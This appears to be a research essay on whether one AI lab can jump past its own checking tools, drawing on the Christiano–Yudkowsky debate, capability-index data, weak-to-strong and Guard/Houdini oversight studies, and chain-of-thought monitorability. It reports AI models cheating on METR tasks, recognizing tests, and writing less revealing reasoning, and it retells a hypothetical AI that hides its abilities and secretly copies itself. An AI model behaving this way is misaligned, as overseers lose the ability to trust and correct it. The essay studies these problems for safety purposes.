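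Such a curve gives little reason to expect gradual progress at a lab that multiplies its resources all at once. If each doubling of effort adds the same number of points, a lab that doubles its effort three times in a year gains three times as many points as a lab that doubles it once. Christiano accepted this for the whole industry. He said his forecast would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He didn't discuss a smaller lab that suddenly gets a leading lab's budget, but the same reasoning applies.

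AlphaGo also shows that progress across a field may not be smooth. A leading lab can't jump further than the frontier does, but in Go the frontier itself jumped by about a decade's worth of progress, because one well-funded lab entered a field where few others were working. Christiano's forecast can hold only if no dangerous capability is in a field as neglected as Go was.

### Protein folding and translation

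Yudkowsky's next example was AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said it had shocked the field even after people had seen the first AlphaFold. He granted that most of its parts probably had precedents somewhere in AI research, but said that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. If he was right, DeepMind's lead came from knowledge that competitors couldn't get simply by spending more.

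When Christiano first heard the example, he guessed that AlphaFold 2 had little economic value and admitted that he didn't know how many people worked on the problem. In the follow-up, he and colleagues tried to settle what would count as evidence. He conceded that AlphaFold 2 counted somewhat against him, and predicted that DeepMind's team would turn out to be large compared with the other teams in the same protein-folding competition. Yudkowsky similarly guessed that DeepMind had perhaps 20 deep-learning researchers and the best earlier group had one to three. He wouldn't have been surprised if DeepMind had used a thousand times more computing power. But he doubted that the small group could have come anywhere near AlphaFold 2 with the same computers, because it wouldn't have thought of DeepMind's approach.

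Christiano's rule was that a team can make giant improvements if it is large compared with all previous work on a problem. A small team might also do so by getting lucky or being much smarter than the others, but this becomes less likely as the field grows.

Christiano had said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling the computing power, and he doubted that even the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had done so. Then he checked the original paper. Transformers matched the earlier results with roughly a tenth of the computing power for translation from English into French, and roughly a hundredth for English into German. He said that this surprised him and counted as evidence against his view, though he wanted to look into the figures.

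He still expected such wins to shrink. He thought a single team's advantage over its contemporaries in machine translation should already be less than tenfold and falling, and that for tasks that could transform the economy, it should be less than twofold. If DeepMind beat Google's other AI lab at translation by a factor of ten the following year, he would count that as significant evidence against his view. Random teams of 10 to 20 people making hundredfold gains shortly before transformative AI would contradict his view about as strongly as anything could.

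The table converts these factors into time so that they are easier to compare with the lags in the previous section. The conversion is rough and relies on Christiano, who suggested elsewhere that a year of software progress might be worth about as much as doubling the hardware.

| Advantage in computing power | Years of software progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 |
| 4 times | 2 |
| 10 times | 3.3 |
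| 100 times | 6.6 |

Even in the most competitive field imaginable, Christiano forecast that one team could be almost a year of software progress ahead of another, nearly twice the six-month lag in the earlier example. When the trailing team learns the leader's trick, it gains all of that progress at once. Christiano's limit therefore keeps the frontier fairly smooth but still permits large jumps in the labs behind it.

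### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that refuted Christiano's view. EfficientZero, a system from outside DeepMind, had learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's own system, MuZero, had trained on 200 million frames, though it also played better. If outsiders had really made learning many times more efficient, they had beaten DeepMind by a wide margin on a problem it cared about deeply.

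Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, noted from the paper's headline figures that the new system scored about 2.7 or 2.8 times as much as the previous best, which he thought was significant but "not crazy". Yudkowsky argued that a ratio of scores was meaningless here and asked how many more frames the old method would need to reach the same level. Christiano agreed with this measure. Shah thought it reasonable, but warned that Atari results are noisy and often stop improving however long the training lasts.

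The writer Gwern Branwen then estimated that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames. Christiano guessed that MuZero was a twofold improvement on the best system of a year earlier, which was perhaps a fourfold improvement on the year before. Together, the three improvements of 4, 2 and 4 times multiply to 32, an average of about 3.2 times a year, so the last one was close to the trend. Christiano suspected that the last improvement was actually more than fourfold, and said that it might then be somewhat surprising.

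Christiano also doubted that DeepMind had been trying to set the record for learning from so few frames. MuZero didn't hold that record even when it came out. A smaller academic group did, with a system that was better at predicting what would happen next in a game but lacked MuZero's method of planning ahead. EfficientZero combined the two strengths. Christiano argued that even a simple combination of the older methods would have beaten the record easily.

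Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, proposed an objection to Christiano on Yudkowsky's behalf. DeepMind had put a lot of work into Atari games and believed that efficient learning was part of the path to human-level AI, yet it had neglected efficient learning on Atari. This was evidence against Christiano's view if smooth progress depends on people working hard on whatever leads to human-level AI. Christiano replied that learning an Atari game in two hours wasn't a very interesting problem. Shah said that DeepMind was large and diverse enough that at least some people there would surely disagree.

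Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, was puzzled for a different reason. EfficientZero's main improvement seemed obvious to her, and people had been discussing it since about 2018. A friend at DeepMind told her that researchers there had tried it before they focused on efficient learning. It hadn't helped with what they were measuring then, so they seem to have ignored it for a while. Just after the argument began, DeepMind published a very similar method.

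By 5 November the claim had failed. Holden Karnofsky, one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, asked why Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn it as soon as he heard the fourfold estimate. Yudkowsky said that he had first thought the gain was tenfold to a hundredfold, and agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement. Three weeks later Christiano listed the points in his favour: the gain was smaller than Yudkowsky had believed, DeepMind had a similar result, and DeepMind hadn't cared much about the measure. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that the evidence had favoured Christiano's view over his own.

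Yudkowsky kept one part of his argument. He thought that if a large gain was possible in Atari learning because nobody had worked hard on it, the line of research that leads to dangerous AI might be just as neglected. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on that research being mainstream. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption", and he thought Atari learning was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be.

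The episode was evidence for smooth progress in the field, but its details are less reassuring about individual labs. Outsiders thought somebody had overtaken DeepMind because they couldn't see its unpublished work. DeepMind already had a large improvement and missed it because it was measuring something else at the time. A lab in that position can make a sudden gain by combining methods it already has, and there may be no sign of it beforehand in the lab's own records.

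### Nobody applied the point to checking tools

No one in these conversations asked what a jump inside one project would do to that project's checking tools. The claim that a lab could outgrow its checking tools while the field moves smoothly is an inference from what Christiano and Yudkowsky said, and we shouldn't credit it to either of them.

Yudkowsky came closest to discussing this in his running commentary on Christiano's essay, which includes a long story about a possible disaster inside DeepMind. The company uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then uses the next version on itself. The result is substantially better at rebuilding AIs, so the excited staff give it ten times as much computing power while they debate whether to warn anyone outside, and they decide not to. The AI eventually works out that it should hide its abilities from people, and builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere.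 Yudkowsky told this story to show that a system can have predecessors with most of the same technology and almost none of the same impact. He didn't compare the staff's tools with those of other labs, and his separate argument about AIs that can conceal everything or nearly everything didn't mention any lab's place in the field.

Yudkowsky also argued that a smooth frontier protects people only if somebody can control the systems on it. Christiano had argued that before one developer gets an overwhelming military advantage from AI, another could get a fairly large one from a slightly weaker system. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes both that everybody can easily align the most powerful AI they can build and that nobody has the kind of technical lead DeepMind then had. If a rival can build an AI almost as strong as the leader's but can trust only a much weaker one, the rival is effectively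 only as strong as the AI it can trust.

When Christiano and colleagues compared the dangers of AI and biotechnology, he said that the basic reason to fear misaligned AI had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed. Speed mattered to him mainly because a fast takeoff makes it more valuable to prepare in advance. He and Yudkowsky were therefore arguing about what people could forecast and how suddenly AI would change the world, and a lab catching up with its rivals has little effect on either.

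The inference relies only on what Yudkowsky and Christiano both accepted, that a single project can jump. Yudkowsky thought one project could leap ahead of everyone, so its own tools would have to handle the same leap. Christiano expected the frontier to advance smoothly even though individual projects jump all the time. On either view, some labs will at times have a model much stronger than any they have checked before.

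Neither man supplied the other premise the inference needs, that good checking tools don't arrive with the jump. Christiano's example gives some reason to question this premise. A lab that can read about batch normalization in a published paper can also read about a monitoring technique, so it might catch up in safety as it catches up in capability. But the lab can see the benefit of a training technique in the new model's scores. To find out whether a borrowed monitor catches deception in that model, it needs a case in which it already knows the model is deceiving it.

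## How large are the leads and jumps of single labs today?

The leading labs overtake each other every few weeks, and their models usually improve by a few points at a time on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A lab that has fallen behind can jump much further. In April 2026, one release raised Meta's ECI score by more than 21 points, but it didn't take the record.

### Leads last weeks

Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest ECI score at each date. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

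The 17 are models, and a model can take the record from another by the same lab, as OpenAI's o1 did from o1-mini. Globaia, a site that redraws Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one lab to another. Its score for GPT-4 is about four points lower than Epoch's score for the original version, so its count may also differ slightly from Epoch's.

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Epoch counts any increase as a new record, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first ECI lead since June 2024. But an Epoch table from about the same time has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new models and tests, which can reverse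 the order of two models this close.

Leads are also small in points. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, it was 2.4 points above the best model from any other lab. GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.0 points ahead in April. At 15 points a year, these leads equal about two and four months of progress.

The top places kept changing in the autumn. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on its composite index. By mid-November, the scores on a new version of that index were 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scores about 57 on the new version, so we can't read the change from 53 to 65 as twelve points of progress. Still, two rival models and its own successor had passed GPT-6 Astra within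 eleven weeks of its launch.

### The labs behind the leaders

Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the frontier. It found that the best ones were about three months behind in October 2025, with an average gap of 7 points. It later estimated that they have been about four months and 8 points behind since January 2026.

The gap in months and the gap in points are not very consistent. At 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months. The gap in points is more useful for predicting jumps, because it is how much a lab has to gain to catch up with the leader.

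Epoch AI also warns that these averages may understate the true gap, because there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for benchmarks. The lag was longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lagging model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, could still turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

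Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

These figures all describe the best model in a group, so single developers can be further behind. In one week of April 2026, xAI released a test version of Grok 4.3 that scored 148.9, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored 149.7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. xAI or DeepSeek would have had to jump about 12 points to match OpenAI, which is more than nine months of progress at the usual rate.

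### Steps inside each lab

The next table compares each of six new models with its lab's previous best score. All scores come from the same edition of the ECI, which Epoch published around June 2026. "Lag before" is how far the lab was behind the record just before the release, and the last column gives the new model's distance from that old record.

| New model | Release | Time since lab's previous best | Lag before | Jump | Against old record |
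|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 4 weeks | 0 | 2.1 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 7 weeks | 0 | 3.4 | +3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 10 weeks | 5.1 | 5.9 | +0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 12 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | 5 months | 4.3 | 7.3 | +3.0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 1 year | 24.9 | 21.5 | −3.3 |

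OpenAI was already in the lead before both of its releases, so each of its jumps raised the record by the full size of the jump. Anthropic's 5.9-point jump in February was larger than either of them, but 5.1 of those points only closed the gap to OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro closed a 4.3-point gap and then raised the record by 3.0 points. It is the closest real case to the trailing lab in the earlier example, which jumped 8.5 points to pass the leader by 1.

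Meta's jump was about six times as large as OpenAI's in the same month. Meta's previous flagship, Llama 4 Maverick, was about 12 points behind the record when it was released in April 2025. The leaders kept improving over the next year while Meta released nothing stronger, which doubled the lag to almost 25 points. Muse Spark closed most of that lag. The jump equals about 17 months of progress at the frontier's usual rate, but it did not raise the record.

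Meta's jump is too large to be explained by uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's interval for Llama 4 Maverick ends at 137.3, and its interval for Muse Spark starts at 151.1, almost 14 points higher. The intervals for GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap heavily, so the size of OpenAI's step is uncertain.

But the table compares public models, and Meta's staff must have worked with other models between those releases. The 21.5 points are therefore an upper limit on the jump from one internal model to the next.

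Anthropic's last row has a similar problem. In the table, Claude Fable 5 scores 2.7 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier. But Anthropic had already given Claude Mythos Preview to partners in April, and that model was probably stronger than Opus 4.8. The step up from Anthropic's best earlier model may therefore have been smaller than 2.7 points.

Leading labs have sometimes made larger jumps too. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In Epoch's figures from May 2026, o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.7 points, and three months later o1 beat o1-mini by 6.1 points. OpenAI had not been far behind before these releases, so its new method moved the frontier itself, beyond any other lab's public models.

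Epoch AI dates a lasting speedup of about 90% in the record's growth to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and labs began using reinforcement learning (training by reward) more heavily. Since then, the record has looked like a steeper line with some uneven steps. A safety team at the leading lab can usually expect its next public model to score 2 to 4 points higher than its last, but the record contains two steps of more than 6 points within about three months.

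The size of a point can change when Epoch updates its scale. In October 2025, Epoch described the gap between o3 and GPT-5 as roughly 7 points. In its mid-2026 table, after Epoch had added tests and refitted the scale, the gap is 2.9 points. Comparing scores from different editions can therefore create a false jump or hide a real one, and a difference of 2 or 3 points is a weak basis for any safety decision. A correction of about 4 points would still leave most of Meta's 21.5 points.

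### A single skill can jump while the index doesn't

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's computer network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The same advance looks larger on one measure than on the other. The average rose by six steps out of 32, which looks like good but ordinary progress. Complete attacks, the outcome defenders fear, went from none to three in ten.

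A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI gets through each step with the same probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is then:

P(finish) = p³²

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |

Raising the success rate of each step by six percentage points makes a finished attack about eight times as likely. These figures are only an illustration, because the real steps aren't equally hard and a model can often try again after a failure. But in any long task where most steps have to work, a small gain in the reliability of each step will lead to a large gain in completed tasks.

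Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies' claims, pointed out that Mythos Preview was near trend on the ECI. This is useful evidence that no general leap had taken place, but weak evidence about hacking, which the ECI barely covers. The model was well ahead of trend on Epoch's cyber index.

AISI's result supports the claim that the model can complete a long attack on a weakly defended network, which Opus 4.6 had not managed. But three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 10% to over 60%, and the simulated network has no staff who notice an intruder and respond.

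Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation released this test in March 2026. It places a model in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The foundation reported that the best model in the spring, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the best in July, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* gives the same figure. Harnesses can change the result a great deal, so we should compare only scores from the standard one.

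Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 167, about 11 points above Opus 4.6. A gain of that size takes roughly nine months at the usual rate, and the two releases were seven months apart. The field therefore progressed only slightly faster than usual on the index, while its top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to well over 50%.

A rise like this doesn't prove that an underlying skill appeared suddenly. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI assumes, scores climb quickly once models approach a test's difficulty, even if capability rises steadily. Labs could also prepare their models using similar games once the test was public. The 30 points also aren't Anthropic's gain from one model to the next, since it released several others between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. Still, the scores show that a lab couldn't have relied on a result near zero in March to predict what its models would be able to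 do in September.

### What labs have and haven't released

The ECI steps above leave out models that only the labs can use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warned that a company could keep its most capable system for internal work, especially for automating its own AI research. The system would then help to build its successor, and the gap between internal and public models could widen without outsiders noticing. This is a reason to expect larger gaps in future, but it doesn't measure the present one.

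OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. The 352-day lead Epoch reports starts with the release, so OpenAI had the model for about a year and a half before a rival released a better one. The seven-month delay alone is longer than any lead in the public record since.

OpenAI's o3 is a more recent example. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024, three days after o1 became available to developers, and released it on 16 April 2025. The released version scores about 4.4 points more than o1. Before that release, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken the public record from o1. Gemini scores about 2 points less than the released o3, so Google may never have been ahead of OpenAI's internal models. We can't be sure, because OpenAI could have improved o3 after announcing it.

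To outsiders, Google appeared to lead OpenAI in late March 2025. If OpenAI already had a model as strong as the o3 it released in April, OpenAI was actually ahead, and its apparent jump that month came only from its decision to release the model.

For late 2026, the evidence is mostly verbal descriptions, like those of Anthropic's Model 2. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also says that labs hold back stronger research models, but it gives no measurements. It says the industry releases a new model every two to six weeks. If so, the public may be less far behind than a long delay for any one model suggests, because other models may have come out in between.

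The two dated cases suggest delays of four to seven months. At 15 points a year, that would be 5 to 9 points if the lab released nothing else of similar strength during the delay. This range is rough and based on two old examples, but it is larger than most of the steps in the table. An outsider who judges a lab by its public models can therefore be wrong by more than the size of the step he is trying to measure.

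### Breaks in older technologies

AI Impacts looked for comparable breaks in the history of technology by collecting records for almost forty trends, such as ship size, bridge length and explosive power. For each new record, its researchers calculated how many years the gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress, and they counted ten years or more as a discontinuity.

Researchers found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain breaks. The ten include the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons.

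The study shows that large breaks happen, but ten in forty is not a base rate. The researchers looked especially at trends where somebody already suspected a break, so their sample contains more breaks than a random one would. Whether a break appears also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons added thousands of years of progress in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear break in explosive power per dollar. Cotra made the same distinction about the first flight.

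By this standard, nothing in the ECI record is a discontinuity. The step to o1-mini was worth about five months of progress at the recent pace, or about ten months at the slower pace before April 2024, both far below the required ten years. But AI progress is so fast that ten years of it would be an enormous step, and a much smaller one could put a lab's staff in serious difficulty.

AI Impacts also studied world records, which don't reveal a lab's jump past its own earlier work if the result falls short of the record. For example, if a shipyard that had only built fishing boats had launched a ship slightly smaller than the *Great Eastern* a year after it, the study would have had no reason to include that ship. Meta's release of Muse Spark was this kind of jump. There is still no comparable historical count of how often single organizations make such jumps, so the few recent AI cases are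 the best evidence available.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky turned part of their disagreement into a forecast of whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, for 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. A smaller company, Harmonic, reported a gold-level result about a week later.

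The result should move us modestly towards Yudkowsky's view. He had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who started with equal confidence in their views should now favor Yudkowsky's by about 67% to 33%. Both had thought the event unlikely. The result shows that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, which is a separate question from whether one lab would get there long before the others.

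On the second question, the result looks more like what Christiano expects. Two large labs reached the same score within days of each other and a third company followed almost at once, so no lab had a secret that kept the others from matching it for even a month.

Progress inside the labs was less even. In 2024, Google DeepMind scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, with a system that worked in a formal mathematical language and took up to three days on some problems. Its 2025 system wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session. The score rose by only 7 points, but the method changed almost completely. Software can check a formal proof line by line, but a person has to read and judge a proof in prose, so Google DeepMind lost the ability to check its system's proofs automatically.

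## Can a lab's existing tools and older models check a much stronger one?

A lab's existing tools can still catch some faults in a stronger model, but they usually become less reliable as the oversight gap grows. An older model may not understand what the new one is doing. Tests can't measure ability beyond their hardest tasks, and monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing that reasoning down. Even so, OpenAI's own tests found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 that led the company to cancel its release.

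### Older models as teachers

A lab can use an older model to train a new one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* because they expected people to have a similar problem supervising AI systems much smarter than themselves. If such a system writes a million lines of complicated code, a person can't reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. In the experiments, a small language model stood in for the person and a large one for the smarter system.

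The researchers first trained the small model on the correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the large model learned from those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), combines the three scores:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

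Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, and the student gets 70% but would have got 80% if it had learned from correct answers. The PGR is then 10/20, or 50%. A PGR of zero means the student did no better than its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues used 22 sets of language questions, a collection of chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to real alignment work. The largest model was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

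The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. On chess, students recovered more than 40% when the gap was small and almost nothing when they learned from the weakest supervisors. On reward modelling, they usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor wasn't far behind.

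A wide gap between the older and newer models clearly hurt results in chess and did much less harm in the language tasks, while reward modelling worked poorly at every gap. The reward modelling result is discouraging for a lab that hopes to use an old model to align a new one, because it suggests that even a modest gap could cause trouble.

Part of the problem was that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling, a student much stronger than its supervisor often improved at first, then got worse as it began to copy the errors. Stopping training at the best point would have helped, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that point, and a lab supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have them. Another remedy rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student,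 this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No remedy worked consistently on all three kinds of task.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reaches a compatible conclusion. It derives limits on the student's errors and finds that these limits come mainly from the weak model and the training objective. The supervisor should be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long. A lab that can't find a stronger supervisor would therefore still benefit from a better-calibrated one.

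Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be. Their large models had already been trained on much human writing about the kinds of questions they had to answer, so a weak supervisor only had to bring out what they had learned. The most important things a superhuman model learns may not appear in any human text. Future models may also be better at imitating their supervisors' errors, because they will have learned so much about how people think.

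The students also had no reason to deceive anyone. A high PGR shows that a weak supervisor can bring out an ability in a cooperative model, which is easier than catching a model that is working against its supervisor.

### Older models as guards

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that harder case. They turned oversight into games between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is:

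P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

| Houdini's lead in the game | Guard's odds | Guard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 1 to 3.2 | 24% |
| 400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

A Guard that is 400 points behind the Houdini stops it about once in eleven attempts. At 800 points behind, the Guard succeeds only about once in a hundred, because doubling the gap squares its odds. A lab that keeps its old overseer while its new model pulls further ahead could therefore quickly lose most of its remaining protection.

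But these ratings measure skill at a particular game, and general ability may affect that skill only weakly. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They propose that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. Suppose that Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched, and that both gain half a point of skill for every point of general ability. A Houdini that is 400 points ahead in general ability is then only 200 points ahead in the game, so the Guard wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

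The researchers then ran four games to see how the two sides' skills actually changed.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of more general ability | Guard's success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | The judge improves, the debaters barely change | 51.7% |
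| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | Houdinis improve faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The percentages in the last column assume that the lab uses a chain of overseers, each somewhat stronger than the last, with the best number of steps. Even with that help, the Guard usually fails. The exception is Debate, where it succeeds 51.7% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% a judge would get right by flipping a coin.

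Some results from the games are also encouraging. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable Houdini did hardly any better than a less capable one, so a jump in the overseen model's ability wouldn't have mattered much. Guards had a low success rate in Wargames, probably because the game was hard for them from the start. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Guards were no worse at spotting working backdoors from strong Houdinis than from weak ones.

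We shouldn't rely on the exact percentages. The strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolated from the fitted lines. The researchers also told the Houdinis to misbehave instead of training them to, because many of the models were proprietary and outsiders couldn't retrain them. A model told to misbehave in a short game may behave quite differently from one that has developed its own reasons to deceive people during long training.

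The most useful result for a lab with a new model is that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task. The lab could measure this effect by having its old and new models play both sides of a realistic game, such as hiding and finding faults in its own code.

### Tests run out of hard tasks

METR's time-horizon tests ran short of hard tasks in 2026, as many cyber tests had when people compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the figure isn't how long the AI itself can keep running. METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was then using.

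In June, METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded GPT-6 Astra. Sol cheated on many of the tasks, so its score depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

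METR didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left it with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier data suggested.

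METR therefore turned to other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had provided, and to the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Other benchmarks can help if the model still fails some of their tasks. The trend is much less useful for finding a jump, because using it to estimate a model's ability assumes that the model is close to the trend.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In November METR updated its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

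Older models may struggle to write harder tests for a new one. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement about work that no program can mark automatically, as does much of checking a stronger model.

Longer tasks won't make the scale easy to interpret either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a new model's time horizon rises tenfold, a lab can't tell from that alone how much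 more capable the model is than its overseers.

Tests can also make a model look too capable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete on its own. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real work is messier than test tasks and models manage much shorter stretches of it. If he is right, a saturated test is less alarming than it looks, and records of everyday work could help a lab estimate what its models can do. But those records come from models helping with ordinary projects, so they are weaker evidence of what a model could do with a thousand attempts at breaking into a server.

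Some tests are still hard enough to show both that a new model is better and that it has limits. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in 53.5% of attempts at an internal hacking test, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. No model solved the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives these figures from OpenAI's safety report.

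According to the same report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. A hard enough hacking challenge is still informative if the model recognizes the test but tries its best, but a test of behaviour such as honesty may lose its value completely, because a dishonest model has a strong incentive to behave well when it thinks it is being watched.

### Written reasoning became less informative

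A monitor much weaker than a reasoning model can spot signs of misbehaviour by reading the model's written "chain of thought". Someone who couldn't plan a bank robbery can still understand a note that says "rob the bank on Friday".

The method works only as long as the model writes such notes. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of this property, monitorability, which concerns how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when a model misbehaves. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released GPT-6 Astra, that monitorability had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's safety report called the fall a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack. The decrease appeared even in tests where OpenAI did nothing to encourage the model to hide its intentions.

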